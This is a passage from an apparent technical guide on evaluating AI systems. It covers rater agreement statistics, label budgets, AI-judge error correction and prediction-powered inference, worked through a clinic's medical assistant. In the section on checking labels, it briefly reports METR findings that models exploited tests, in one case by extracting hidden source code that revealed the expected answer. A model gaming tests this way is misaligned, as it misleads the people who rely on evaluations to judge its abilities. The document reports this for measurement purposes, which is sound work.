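The two doctors agree on 292 of the 300 answers, or 97.3%, which is only slightly more than we would expect by chance. Each doctor flagged 6 answers, or 2%. If both had flagged 2% at random, they would have agreed on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.1% of the answers on average.

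Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The doctors' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.9733 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Both doctors flagged only 2 of the 10 answers that at least one of them flagged.

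Kappa depends heavily on how common the failures are. If half the answers were harmful and the doctors again disagreed on 8, kappa would be 0.95. Afrasyab therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the raters flag. *Beyond Factual QA* (2026), a study of AI answers to people seeking mentorship, uses the related AC2 for the same reason.

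For the clinic's table, AC1 is 0.97, mainly because the doctors agree about the many acceptable answers. Kappa is low because they rarely agree about the harmful ones, which matter more to the clinic. The clinic should therefore publish all four counts and an interval for kappa, which runs from roughly 0 to 0.7 because the doctors flagged so few answers.

A low kappa can also be wrongly blamed on the rarity of failures. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians labelled 234 answers from a medical test of a language model. They agreed with each other 93.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, but each agreed with an AI judge only about 82% of the time, with kappas of 0.36 and 0.26. The paper attributes the lower kappas to the rarity of positive labels rather than to real disagreement. Rarity can't be the main reason, because the physicians reached 0.78 on the same answers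 and disagreed with the judge almost three times as often as with each other.

For larger panels, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with scales such as 1 to 5. A simple correlation is no substitute, because it ignores whether one rater gives higher scores than another overall. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own test, in which three people rated how well AI-chosen emojis captured the emotion in Bangla sentences. They had first reported correlations of about 0.17 between raters as low but positive agreement, but alpha was 0.014, or practically zero. One rater gave an average of 2.9 out of 5 and another gave 4.4.

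### How much a majority vote helps

If three raters are each right 85% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 94% of the time. All three are right in 61% of cases (0.85³), and exactly two are right in 33% (3 × 0.85² × 0.15). With five such raters, the majority is right 97% of the time.

These figures assume that the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose one answer in ten involves a drug interaction that none of the doctors knows about, so they all get it wrong. To be right 85% of the time overall, each doctor must be right on 94.4% of the other answers. The majority is then right only 89% of the time, and adding more doctors with the same gap in knowledge could not raise that above 90%. Adding a pharmacist, who is more likely to know about the interaction, would probably help more than adding a fourth doctor.

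Even a majority vote that is right 94% of the time can overstate the failure rate when harm is rare. If 3 of the 300 answers are harmful, and raters mislabel 15% of harmful and acceptable answers alike, the majority will probably catch all 3. It will also wrongly flag about 18 of the 297 acceptable answers, so the assistant will seem to fail 7% of the time instead of 1%.

### More answers, or more raters for each answer?

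Suppose the clinic can pay for about 900 labels and has more careful doctors. Each one catches 85% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the true failure rate is 1%, the clinic can expect these results:

| Plan | Average result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 900 answers, one doctor each | 2.8% | 0.55 points |
| 300 answers, majority of three doctors | 1.1% | 0.6 points |
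| 850 answers, one doctor each, then two more doctors for each flagged answer | 0.9% | 0.3 points |

With one doctor per answer, most of the flags are false. The last plan does best because it uses the extra labels on the 24 or so answers where they are most likely to change the result. Its main weakness is that nobody rechecks harmful answers that the first doctor passed, so another doctor should also read a random sample of all the passed answers.

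Labelling many outputs with few raters each works well here because there is usually a right answer about whether a dose is dangerous. There may be no right answer about whether a reply is condescending, in which case the clinic might want to know what share of patients would find it condescending.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. They used five sets of human labels:

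- 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had labelled for toxicity
- 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had labelled for safety
- 4,554 texts that 4,309 people from 21 countries had labelled for offensiveness
- 2,000 tweets about jobs, with labels from five people for each of two questions, which count as two sets

The researchers fitted a simulator to each set. For every item, it draws the share of people who would choose each label. Simulated raters and model A pick labels according to those shares, while model B picks labels according to the shares mixed with random noise. They varied the total number of human labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked when a significance test could detect that A was better.

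The best number of raters per item depended on how the models were scored. One score was accuracy, the share of items on which a model's most common label matched the raters' most common label. At the smallest total number of labels that gave a significant result, one or two raters per item worked best for four of the five sets. Another score compared the whole spread of labels, so a comment that 6 in 10 people call toxic counted differently from one that 9 in 10 call toxic. For that score, 40 to 240 raters per item worked best, with totals of 250 to 1,000 labels.

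Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual 1 to 5 raters per item are often too few, that testers often need more than 10, and that around 1,000 labels can be enough. That advice applies when the spread of opinion matters. Even then, a budget of 1,000 labels with 120 raters per item covers only about 8 comments, too few to represent a whole website reliably. For the same score, the simulations gave the narrowest confidence intervals with 10 raters or fewer. Pandita and colleagues hadn't checked their results on newly collected labels. Their simulated models label texts, as an AI judge does, so the study is more useful for choosing a judge than for estimating the assistant's failure rate.

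The simulator also treated labels on different items as independent, but in practice the same people label many items. In the follow-up *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this by resampling the toxicity data in its original batches of 20 comments, where the same people labelled every comment in a batch. The smallest total number of labels that gave a significant result for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

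Sadab and Sakhawat show that a small panel of raters can mislead. Three raters scored eight AI systems on 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. In the usual analysis, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly, but no pair did when the three raters were treated as a sample of possible raters. Removing one rater changed the winner in two of the three possible cases, and one system's rank ranged from first to last.

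The error in a system's average score has three parts:

error variance = V₁/raters + V₂/items + V₃/(raters × items)

V₁ measures how much individual raters favour particular systems, V₂ measures how much better or worse particular systems do on particular items, and V₃ is the remaining variation. Adding items never reduces V₁. For example, one of the three raters gave much higher scores to longer strings of emojis and another didn't, so scoring more sentences would only have measured those preferences more precisely. A reliable ranking from 290 sentences would need 27 raters, and no number of sentences would make a ranking from three raters reliable.

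If one of the clinic's doctors dislikes long answers and the new version writes longer ones, the same thing will happen. Large preference studies need far more people. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares synthetic voices in Indian languages, rankings became stable with about 100 to 200 raters.

### When disagreement is the result

If 4 out of 10 doctors call an answer harmful, the criteria may be unclear or some of the doctors may have missed something. The clinic can fix both by rewriting the criteria and asking for new labels. If the doctors still split 4 to 6, they may disagree about the medicine, such as how long a parent should watch a fever before calling. A majority vote would record the answer as acceptable, even though many doctors would tell their own patients something else.

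Disagreement can also follow a pattern. Suppose 10% of patients find the assistant's tone insulting and nearly all of them are over 70. The majority label would be "acceptable", even though the disagreement is evidence that the clinic may lose older patients. To detect the pattern, the clinic needs to recruit enough raters in each age group and keep each rater's labels.

### What independence means

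People often ask for "independent" labels without saying what the labels should be independent of. There are at least four possibilities:

- The developer's interest in the result. A doctor who works for the developer may see borderline answers more kindly. Afrasyab, a physician at the company Kinvectum, couldn't find a third outside clinician and became the third rater. The paper discloses the conflict and compares the AI judges with each outside clinician separately. (Outside evaluators can have conflicts too.)
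- The AI judge's verdict. Raters should give their own label before they see the machine's, which is called blind labelling.
- The other raters. Separate rooms help, but doctors who all trained at the same hospital may still share its blind spots.
- The tuning of the system. If the developer spent months adjusting the assistant to satisfy one doctor, that doctor's labels will flatter it, even on new prompts.

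*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on blind labelling, run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In it, 410 crowd workers labelled quotes from community discussions, mostly about health and vaccine decisions in New York. Five people labelled each quote. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw a language model's suggested labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

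The suggestions did not save time. Workers spent 54 seconds per quote on the New York discussions without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. People with suggestions felt more confident in most conditions. They also adopted many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers scored language models against these labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

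The clinic would have the same problem if its doctors saw the AI judge's verdicts first. They would agree with the judge more often, and the judge would look more accurate than it is. The experiment used crowd workers, subjective themes and models from 2023 and 2024, so the effect on doctors checking doses could be smaller. But blind labelling adds almost no work, and the clinic can still use the judge's verdicts afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of inferring facts about speakers from what they say, showed annotators the model's labels only after they had given their own. An expert then settled the disagreements. In several cases the model's labels reflected a clue the annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

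Blinding should also cover which answers the doctors receive. If they receive only the 3 flagged answers, they know that the judge flagged every one. The clinic should mix those 3 with unflagged answers in random order.

### Doctors or crowd workers?

Suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour and takes three minutes per answer, while a crowd worker costs $15 an hour and takes one minute. A doctor's label then costs $7.50 and a crowd worker's costs 25 cents, so the clinic could buy eleven crowd labels for $2.75, less than the cost of one doctor's label.

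Whether crowd workers should label the outputs depends on how likely each worker is to spot a problem. If each has a 70% chance, a majority of eleven will spot it 92% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, which is optimistic for a rare drug interaction, the majority will spot it only 25% of the time. A majority vote is more accurate than a single worker only when each worker is right more than half the time.

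Crowd workers also make careless mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed, and workers failed 11.6% of them.

Doctors can be unreliable raters too. For *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians labelled AI answers to clinical questions. One physician called 87.8% of the 90 answers in one set unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another set. That physician gave almost identical explanations for 79 of those 90 answers and flagged none as cut off, while the other two flagged 17 and 19. The researchers excluded the physician's labels for that set. On a later set, two of the physicians agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.92), but the third agreed with them much less (kappas of 0.51 to 0.57).

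With only one physician, the researchers could not have compared that physician's labels with anyone else's. The clinic should therefore have at least two doctors label some of the same answers, and it can include a few answers with an obvious error to check that each doctor is reading them. It needs doctors or pharmacists to judge harm, but patients are better judges of whether an answer is clear, and they also cost less.

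### What people find when they check the labels

Careful human review can change a result far more than a larger sample would. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In the GPT-5.4 test mentioned earlier, which OpenAI describes, removing successes that came from exploiting the test cut this estimate from about 13 hours to about 6.

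For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) published the estimate under three ways of treating such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. This clearly isn't a genuine success, but the model might still have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding the runs also affects the result, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

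According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, six per task. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

In other cases the reference itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a solution is correct. Three experts had independently reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. An additional team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

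- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name, which the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The audit picked tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But it comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. If all of those were impossible, a model could legitimately score no more than 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and there was evidence that the model had seen some of the material in training.

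OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five trained engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the machine's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, while a researcher working with AI agents identified 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which were the main issue in 9.4% of all the tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Since the engineers looked only at flagged tasks, some of the other 445 may also be broken.

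MMLU, the general-knowledge test, has the same problem. Understanding AI estimates that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that scores much above 93% is probably reproducing the mistakes.

### How many labels to check

The clinic can ask a senior pharmacist to check a random sample of the doctors' labels. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) explain how to plan such a check in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They point out that raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, and that projects often choose how many labels to check with no statistical justification.

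If 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, checking 100 labels from the batch gives an estimated error rate of 5%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Checking 200 reduces the margin to 2.75 points. The paper recommends exact (Clopper-Pearson) intervals for these estimates.

Often the clinic only needs to decide whether to accept the labels or send them back. Acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, does this with fewer checks than estimating the error rate would take. The clinic chooses an acceptable error rate, a higher unacceptable one, and how often it is willing to decide wrongly in each case. Suppose the two error rates are 2% and 5%. If the pharmacist checks 230 labels and accepts the batch with 8 errors or fewer, a large batch with 2% errors will pass 96% of the time and one with 5% errors will pass 18% of the time. The pharmacist can stop checking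 at the ninth error.

The pharmacist can save more work by deciding after each label whether to accept, reject or continue. Klie and colleagues simulated this method on a set of film reviews in which about 2% of the labels were wrong. Under their more relaxed settings, it took 155 checks on average, compared with 305 for a fixed sample. Estimating the error rate instead took 260 or 501 checks, depending on the rate they assumed in advance.

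Some projects set a threshold without planning the sample. In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical labelling project, annotators had to rework a batch if fewer than 95% of the sampled items were good enough. The reliability of this check depends on the sample size. With 20 sampled items, a batch with a 10% error rate would still pass 39% of the time.

When harmful answers are rare, it's better for the pharmacist to check every flagged answer and then a random sample of the rest than to check a random sample of all the labels. If three doctors label each of the 300 answers and 3 answers are harmful, only 9 of the 900 labels concern a harmful answer, and a sample of 230 labels would include about 2 of them. The pharmacist could then find almost no errors even if the doctors missed every harmful answer. Checking the flagged answers separately still leaves some uncertainty about the rest. If the pharmacist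 reads 100 of the 297 unflagged answers and finds nothing wrong, as many as 7 of the other 197 could still be harmful.

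## How many human labels are needed when an AI judge does most of the grading?

An AI judge can read 10,000 answers overnight, but it makes two kinds of mistake: it passes some harmful answers and flags some acceptable ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If f is the assistant's true failure rate, then on average:

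flagged rate = f × sensitivity + (1 − f) × (1 − specificity)

The first part comes from real failures and the second from false alarms. Solving for f gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The clinic's judge flagged 3 of 300 answers, or 1%, but the corrected failure rate depends on the judge's error rates. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, the corrected rate is 0%, because false alarms alone would explain the 3 flags. If it raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful answers, the corrected rate is 0.01/0.5, or 2%, which is twice what the clinic allows.

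According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's labels as correct or apply rough fixes, such as combining its answers to several prompts.

### How well does the clinic need to know the judge's errors?

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the clinic needs a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both the doctors and the judge have labelled. (The doctors' reference labels come from the procedure in the previous section.) A small calibration set gives uncertain error rates, and that uncertainty carries over into the corrected result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes it. They score correct answers, so their formula has to be turned around for failures:

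variance = [F(1 − F)/n + f² × Se(1 − Se)/h + (1 − f)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/a] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here F is the share of the n test answers that the judge flags, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and h and a are the numbers of harmful and acceptable answers in the calibration set. Before using the formula, the tester adds about two flags and two passes to the test results. The tester also adds one right and one wrong verdict to the calibration results for harmful answers, and the same to those for acceptable answers. These additions keep the interval from becoming too narrow when the judge makes no mistakes in a small sample.

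Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge catches 70% of wrong answers, passes 90% of right ones, and flags 70% of a practically unlimited test set. An interval less than 10 percentage points wide then requires about 200 calibration labels, half on wrong answers and half on right ones. This case is favourable because the corrected failure rate comes out at 100%, which cuts the interval off on one side. If the judge flagged 50% of the answers, the same formula would require nearly 900 labels.

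A 1% limit is much more demanding. Say the clinic's calibration set has 50 harmful answers, of which the judge catches 40, and 200 acceptable ones, of which it wrongly flags 2. If the judge then flags 3 of 300 test answers, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from 0% to about 3%. If it graded 30,000 prompts and again flagged 1%, the upper end would still be about 1.5%. Two mistakes in 200 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, and having the judge grade more prompts doesn't narrow that range.

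Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same reasoning into a pass mark. With these error rates, the judge would flag 1.79% of the answers of an assistant exactly at the 1% limit. The pass mark has to be lower, to allow for uncertainty in the test and the calibration. For 10,000 prompts and the calibration set above, it comes to about 0.6%. The judge would flag about 1% of a perfect assistant's answers, so even a perfect assistant would fail. (The formula uses a bell curve, which Feng and colleagues warn may be inaccurate for rare failures.)

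Under these conditions the clinic might do better without a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels on a random sample of answers. If the judge is equally good at recognising harmful and acceptable answers, the correction is never worthwhile when the judge is right less than 85% of the time, and at a failure rate of 1% the judge has to be right just over 99% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on people's votes between chatbots was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

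Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the calibration labels between the two kinds of answer. For a fairly accurate judge, the interval is narrowest when:

harmful / acceptable = (flagged / passed) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate)

For the clinic, this is (1/99) × √(20%/1%), or about 0.045. A calibration set of 250 would have about 11 harmful answers and 239 acceptable ones. In practice, the tester starts with a pilot of perhaps 10 of each kind, estimates the two error rates, and decides how to divide the rest.

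The clinic can avoid most of the trouble with false alarms by having doctors read every flagged answer. This is practical because, at a 1% failure rate, the judge in this example would flag about 180 answers in 10,000. Once the doctors have removed the false alarms, the clinic no longer needs a precise estimate of specificity, but it still doesn't know how many harmful answers the judge passed.

### Failures that the judge misses

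Doctors can check the judge by reading a random sample of the answers it passed. If they read 100 and find nothing harmful, up to 2.95% of passed answers could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. Having the judge pass more answers wouldn't lower this bound. To get it below 1%, the doctors would have to read 299 passed answers and find nothing harmful, which is the same number they would need without a judge.

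The clinic can make a stronger claim if it knows the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches 80% of failures, an assistant that fails on 1% of prompts produces a caught failure on only 0.8%. The equation behind the rule of three then requires 373 clean results instead of 299. If the judge catches only half of the failures, it requires 598. The judge's sensitivity is also an estimate, and 40 catches out of 50 give an exact 95% interval from 66% to 90%. A cautious clinic would therefore plan for 66% and use 453 prompts. With only the 11 harmful answers that the division rule gives, 9 catches would leave an interval from 48% to 98%, and a cautious clinic would need more than 600 prompts. Once doctors are reading every flag, the clinic should therefore collect more harmful answers than the division rule gives.

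If 1% of the assistant's answers are harmful, a random sample of 250 would contain only two or three, so finding 50 is hard. The clinic could take harmful answers from earlier, worse versions of the assistant, or from tests in which people tried to provoke them. Doctors have to identify these answers without the judge's help, because if the judge flagged every known failure, its measured sensitivity will be 100% even if it missed others.

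Even a carefully measured sensitivity may not apply to the final test. Harmful answers written by testers may be more obviously wrong than the assistant's own mistakes. Using the judge during development causes a worse problem. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and the judge catches four in five of these but always misses the same kind. After the developer fixes everything the judge flags, 1% of answers are still harmful, but the judge flags nothing in a new test. The clinic should therefore measure sensitivity on failures that remain after tuning, or use a different judge for the final test.

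### Prediction-powered inference

There is another way to combine the two kinds of label, which doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. The judge labels a large number N of answers, and doctors and the judge both label a random sample of n others. Count a harmful label as 1 and an acceptable one as 0. The estimate is:

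judge's average on the N answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the n answers

Each missed failure in the human sample pushes the estimate up, and each false alarm pushes it down. If the judge flags 1.8% of 10,000 answers, and in a sample of 1,000 it misses 2 failures and raises 10 false alarms, the correction is −0.8 points and the estimate is 1.0%. The variance is:

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n

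The first term is very small when the judge grades many answers, so the precision depends on how often the doctors and the judge disagree. In this example they disagree on 1.2% of answers, while only 1% of answers are harmful. The correction is therefore noisier than the doctors' labels alone, so the clinic would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge.

A tuned version fixes this by giving the judge's labels less weight, about 0.4 in this case. With the best weight, the variance is:

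variance = σ²/n × (1 − R² × N/(N + n))

σ² is the variance of the human labels, and R² is the squared correlation between the human and the judge's labels. If the judge is uninformative, R² is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. With large samples the tuned method is never worse than using the human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that even the untuned method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the calibration and test answers come from the same population. They compared the methods on real votes between pairs of chatbots, using about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair. The tuned method gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, the untuned one 35 to 44 points, and Rogan-Gladen 76 to 96 points. The judge's uncorrected results were much worse than any of these, and for three of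 the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair, their intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 repetitions.

To plan a study, the clinic has to know how many labels the judge will save. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a simple rule: when the judge grades far more answers than the humans do, the number of human labels falls by a share of about R². For pass/fail labels, R² can be calculated from the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity. At a failure rate of 1%, a study that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge needs roughly this many with one:

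| Failures caught | False alarms | Agreement with doctors | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 94.9% | 900 |
| 80% | 1% | 98.8% | 650 |
| 95% | 1% | 99.0% | 540 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 290 |
| None | None | 99.0% | 1,000 |

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms saves more labels than catching more failures. The last judge in the table passes every answer, so it agrees with the doctors 99% of the time but saves no labelling work. The lowest label counts are too low, because 290 random answers would contain only about 3 harmful ones, too few for the bell curve that the formula relies on.

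### When the calibration set differs from the test

Prediction-powered inference needs the doctors' sample to be a random draw from the same population as the test. The clinic's calibration set, with 50 harmful answers and 200 acceptable ones, is very different from such a sample. The doctors call 20% of its answers harmful and the judge flags 16.8% (42 of 250), so the average correction is +3.2 points. Adding this to the 1% that the judge flagged in the test would give a failure rate of 4.2%, mostly because the calibration set contains so many harmful answers.

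The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't have this problem. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the share of failures differs between the calibration and test sets, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In simulations where half of the test answers were correct, they varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The other corrections became biased as the shares diverged, but Rogan-Gladen did not.

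But a judge's sensitivity and specificity can also change from one system to another. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge Claude Opus 4 against three other models. When people had preferred the other model, the judge agreed 74% of the time for one opponent, 50% for another and 44% for the third. Each estimate comes from a few dozen votes, so some of the variation is noise, but a tester shouldn't assume that a judge calibrated on one system will be equally accurate on another.

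If the judge is worse at long answers, for instance, the clinic can estimate the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers, correct each group's result, and combine the two. Each group then needs its own calibration labels. When the assistant is updated, the clinic should label some of the new version's answers instead of relying entirely on last year's calibration set.

### Why a judge may not even halve the work

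Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, under fairly general conditions, no correction method can beat a tuned estimate like the one above, and that this estimate reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − R²). They also showed that R² can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system it grades. In that case, even unlimited judge labels help no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

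For example, if the assistant fails on 1% of answers, a judge that is no more accurate than the assistant must also be wrong on at least 1% of them. R² is highest when the judge is wrong on exactly 1% and all its errors are false alarms. It then catches every failure but also flags one acceptable answer for each, so half of its flags are wrong and R² is just under one half. If it also misses some failures, R² is lower.

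The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The judge agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds.
- The labels are pass or fail. (Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities.)
- The method has to be unbiased and treats the judge as a black box.
- The humans label a random sample of answers.

The first assumption fits best when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. If the clinic gives the judge a table of correct doses, checking an answer may be much easier than writing one. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to such cases. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the system's mistakes, prediction-powered inference can gain at most a factor of 2/ε. In the table above, the judge with 99.7% agreement makes about 0.3 times as many mistakes as the assistant, so the limit is a factor of 6.7, compared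 with an actual gain of 3.4.

In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, adding an AI judge's grades usually increased the effective number of human labels by a factor of less than two. On MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, GPT-4's judgements nearly doubled the effective number of expert labels for some models, but never fully doubled it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Today's judges are far better, but so are the systems they grade, and the mathematical limit depends on how the judge compares with the system it grades.

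Dorner and colleagues also explain why a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models wrongly. A judge that agrees with humans 95% of the time could overstate one model's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5. Unless the true scores are more than 10 points apart, it might rank the two models in the wrong order.

The clinic can get around the limit by having doctors label every answer the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. The judge that catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 1% of good answers would flag about 360 of 20,000 answers from an assistant that fails 1% of the time. If doctors read all of these and 640 random passed answers, their 1,000 labels estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 2,900 random labels would. The gain is much smaller when the goal is an upper bound on harmful answers. If the 640 passed answers are all clean,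 up to 0.47% of all passed answers could still be harmful, whereas 1,000 clean random answers would have put the bound for all answers at 0.3%.

### Replacing the raters or keeping their labels

Some researchers would rather know whether they can stop using human raters altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this, with at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items:

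1. Leave out one rater, and measure how well that rater's labels and the model's labels each match those of the remaining raters.
2. Test whether the model does at least as well as the rater who was left out, minus an allowance for the extra cost of human labels.
3. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
4. If the model wins against at least half of the raters, use it in their place.

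On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with at least one prompting method. Calderon and colleagues conclude that when a model passes, researchers can confidently rely on its labels.

The basic version of the test would be far too easy for the clinic's judge to pass. If three doctors label 100 random answers and agree that one is harmful, a judge that labels every answer harmless ties with each doctor on 99 answers and loses on one. With an allowance of 10 points, it beats all three doctors and qualifies to replace them. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for unbalanced labels and suggest a stricter threshold where the stakes are high. The clinic would need both, and many more harmful answers in its labelled sample.

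Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to replacing human raters once the judge has shown enough agreement with them. In this practice, researchers use the human labels only to approve the judge, then discard them and report the judge's results alone. Kim also notes that agreement can vary a lot within one study. In earlier research on empathic communication, weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a reply.

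Kim instead proposes having the judge rate everything and experts rate a planned random subsample, then using both sets of ratings in the final estimate. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and R² is 0.7, then 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings give the same precision. With 400 judge ratings, about 92 human ratings are enough. However many answers the judge rates, the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7), or 60.

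Experts can also rate more answers of the kinds that the judge grades unreliably. This takes up to 12.9% fewer ratings than spreading them evenly when R² is 0.8 for one kind of answer and 0.1 for another, but barely 2% fewer when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. The main danger in planning this way is that a small pilot will overestimate R², and the study will then collect too few human ratings. Kim's method also assumes the expert ratings are correct, so it doesn't correct for inconsistency among the experts.

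The replacement test makes sense for a researcher who would otherwise hire one more annotator and can tolerate some label errors. For a release decision, Kim's argument is stronger. The clinic has already paid for the doctors' labels, and discarding them makes the result less accurate and less certain.

### A labelling plan

Suppose the clinic wants to show that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful, and hopes that the true rate is about 0.5%. With doctors labelling every answer, this would take 1,940 prompts. With a judge, it could proceed as follows:

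1. Choose the judge and its instructions on a separate set of labelled answers. Feng and colleagues warn that choosing the judge and estimating its errors on the same data makes it more likely that an unsafe system will pass. In their tests on toxic comments, combining several prompts also gave a better judge than either of two single prompts.
2. Measure the judge's sensitivity on 50 harmful answers that doctors found without it. The rest of this plan assumes that the judge catches 40, so that its sensitivity is at least 66%.
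3. Run the assistant on 10,000 new prompts like those that patients send, and have the judge grade the answers. If it raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable answers, it will flag about 140 in total.
4. Mix the flagged answers with 300 random passed ones, and have doctors label them all without seeing the judge's verdicts.
5. Count the flagged answers that the doctors confirm as harmful. At a true rate of 0.5%, there will be about 40. The upper limit for the rate of caught failures is then 0.54%, and dividing by 66% gives an upper limit of 0.82% for all failures. (Each limit has 97.5% confidence, so the two together have at least 95%.) The clinic can accept up to 50 confirmed failures and still stay below 1%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 95% of the time.
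6. Look at the 300 passed answers. If three or more are harmful, the judge is probably missing more than a third of the failures, and the clinic should measure its sensitivity again before making any claim.

This takes about 490 human labels, not counting second opinions or the work of finding the 50 harmful answers. At $7.50 per label, they cost about $3,700 instead of $14,600.

The saving depends on the judge catching the assistant's remaining failures at the same rate as it caught the 50 known ones. If the clinic doesn't want to assume this, it has to rely on the 300 passed answers. Even if they are all clean, the upper limit for the overall failure rate is about 1.75%. The clinic should report that figure next to the 0.82%, so that whoever decides about the release can see how much of the claim depends on the judge.

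## How many people must take part in a study of what users can do with the system?

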